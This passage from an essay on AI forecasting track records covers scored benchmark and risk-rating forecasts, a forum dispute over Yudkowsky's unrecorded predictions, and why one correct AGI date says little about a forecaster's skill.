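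Their forecasts of danger were mixed. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cyberattacks, 30% for biological and similar weapons, and 65% for models acting on their own. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts' Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50%, although three questions are too few to judge anyone by.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that the good benchmark forecasts would "naively" suggest that HLMI is on track for 2030. The qualifier is needed because participants who expected HLMI after 2030 did just as well as those who expected it sooner, so the results give no reason to prefer the earlier date. Ege Erdil, for example, can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still expect full automation to take much longer, because he thinks the benchmarks leave out most of the work.

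Some well-known forecasters who expect AGI soon did very well as individuals. Ajeya Cotra came third, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, came 41st of 413. Kokotajlo did worst on RE-Bench, where he expected progress to be faster than it was.

### Records that nobody wrote down

In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (May 2022), the forum user Jotto999 complained that Yudkowsky was sneering at Metaculus forecasters without making forecasts that anyone could score. Yudkowsky had mocked people who "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions". Jotto999 argued that a real track record needs forecasts that are written down in advance, clear enough to settle, stated as probabilities, and numerous enough to rule out luck. Yudkowsky had declined to give probabilities for particular years, partly because he feared the numbers would be worse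 than his intuitions.

Yudkowsky replied that in April he had asked what the Metaculus forecast would look like in three more years, implying that it would fall again, and it fell sharply within a month. Another user, Eli Tyre, objected that if it hadn't fallen, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question. This seems a decisive reason not to count the remark as a forecast. Besides, the Metaculus forecast moves so much that anyone following it could safely have predicted another five-year drop at some point in three years.

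Kokotajlo made a better defence of Yudkowsky. He said that Yudkowsky had never claimed a great forecasting record, and Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied". Kokotajlo also thought Yudkowsky's main point was right. Gato had only combined methods that were already public, so the forecasters should have changed their forecasts before it appeared. One of those forecasters answered that he had doubted whether anybody would bother to combine language and games in a single system, and Gato showed that somebody would. So at least some of the change in forecasts that Yudkowsky mocked was reasonable.

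Arguments in words can still count as evidence if someone recorded them at the time. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson predicted that machines would learn to use CYC, a hand-built encyclopedia of common sense, well before they could use ordinary human writing. Language models proved him wrong. But Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that Yudkowsky had imagined a small team suddenly overtaking the world, while AI had become a business of huge projects. Christiano thought Yudkowsky had done better overall in 2008, but only after setting aside Yudkowsky's forecasts from before 2002, which Christiano called "insane". That exclusion matters because people can nearly always find a good record if they choose which of their old opinions to count.

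Yudkowsky's one relevant written forecast gave AI a 16% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Christiano gave it 8% and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. AI won gold, which favours Yudkowsky over Christiano by two to one. Christiano had expected the result to be mostly noise, and a factor of two from a single event is not much more than noise.

### A method or a lucky date

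If AGI arrives in 2029, Kurzweil will look like a prophet, but somebody was always going to. Suppose 95 people, as many as there are dates in Armstrong and Sotala's collection, each picked a year at random from a span of fifty. If AGI arrived during that span, the chance that at least one of them had named the exact year would be

$$1-\left(\frac{49}{50}\right)^{95}\approx 85\%$$

A correct date is therefore weak evidence of skill unless the forecaster also got other things right for the same reasons. Kurzweil and Legg both reasoned from the growth of computing power. They expected machines to become more capable as computers became cheaper, without knowing which program would make them so. Since 2012 this has been a much better guide than researchers' assessments of their own field. Kokotajlo wrote in 2022 that people who compared computers with brains in earlier decades had done "remarkably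 well", and much better than Yudkowsky. Simon had no comparable argument for his forecast of twenty years, and Musk's promise of a million cars within a year didn't follow from any trend in computing.

But the method gives only a rough date. A forecaster has to estimate how much computing power AGI needs, and Cotra's estimates ran from $10^{28}$ to $10^{41}$ operations. She and Kurzweil started from much the same idea, but she arrived at 2052 and he arrived at 2029. If either year turns out to be right, that will be mostly luck. Still, reasoning from computing power gave people a good argument for expecting AGI in the first half of this century, when many experts expected it later or never.
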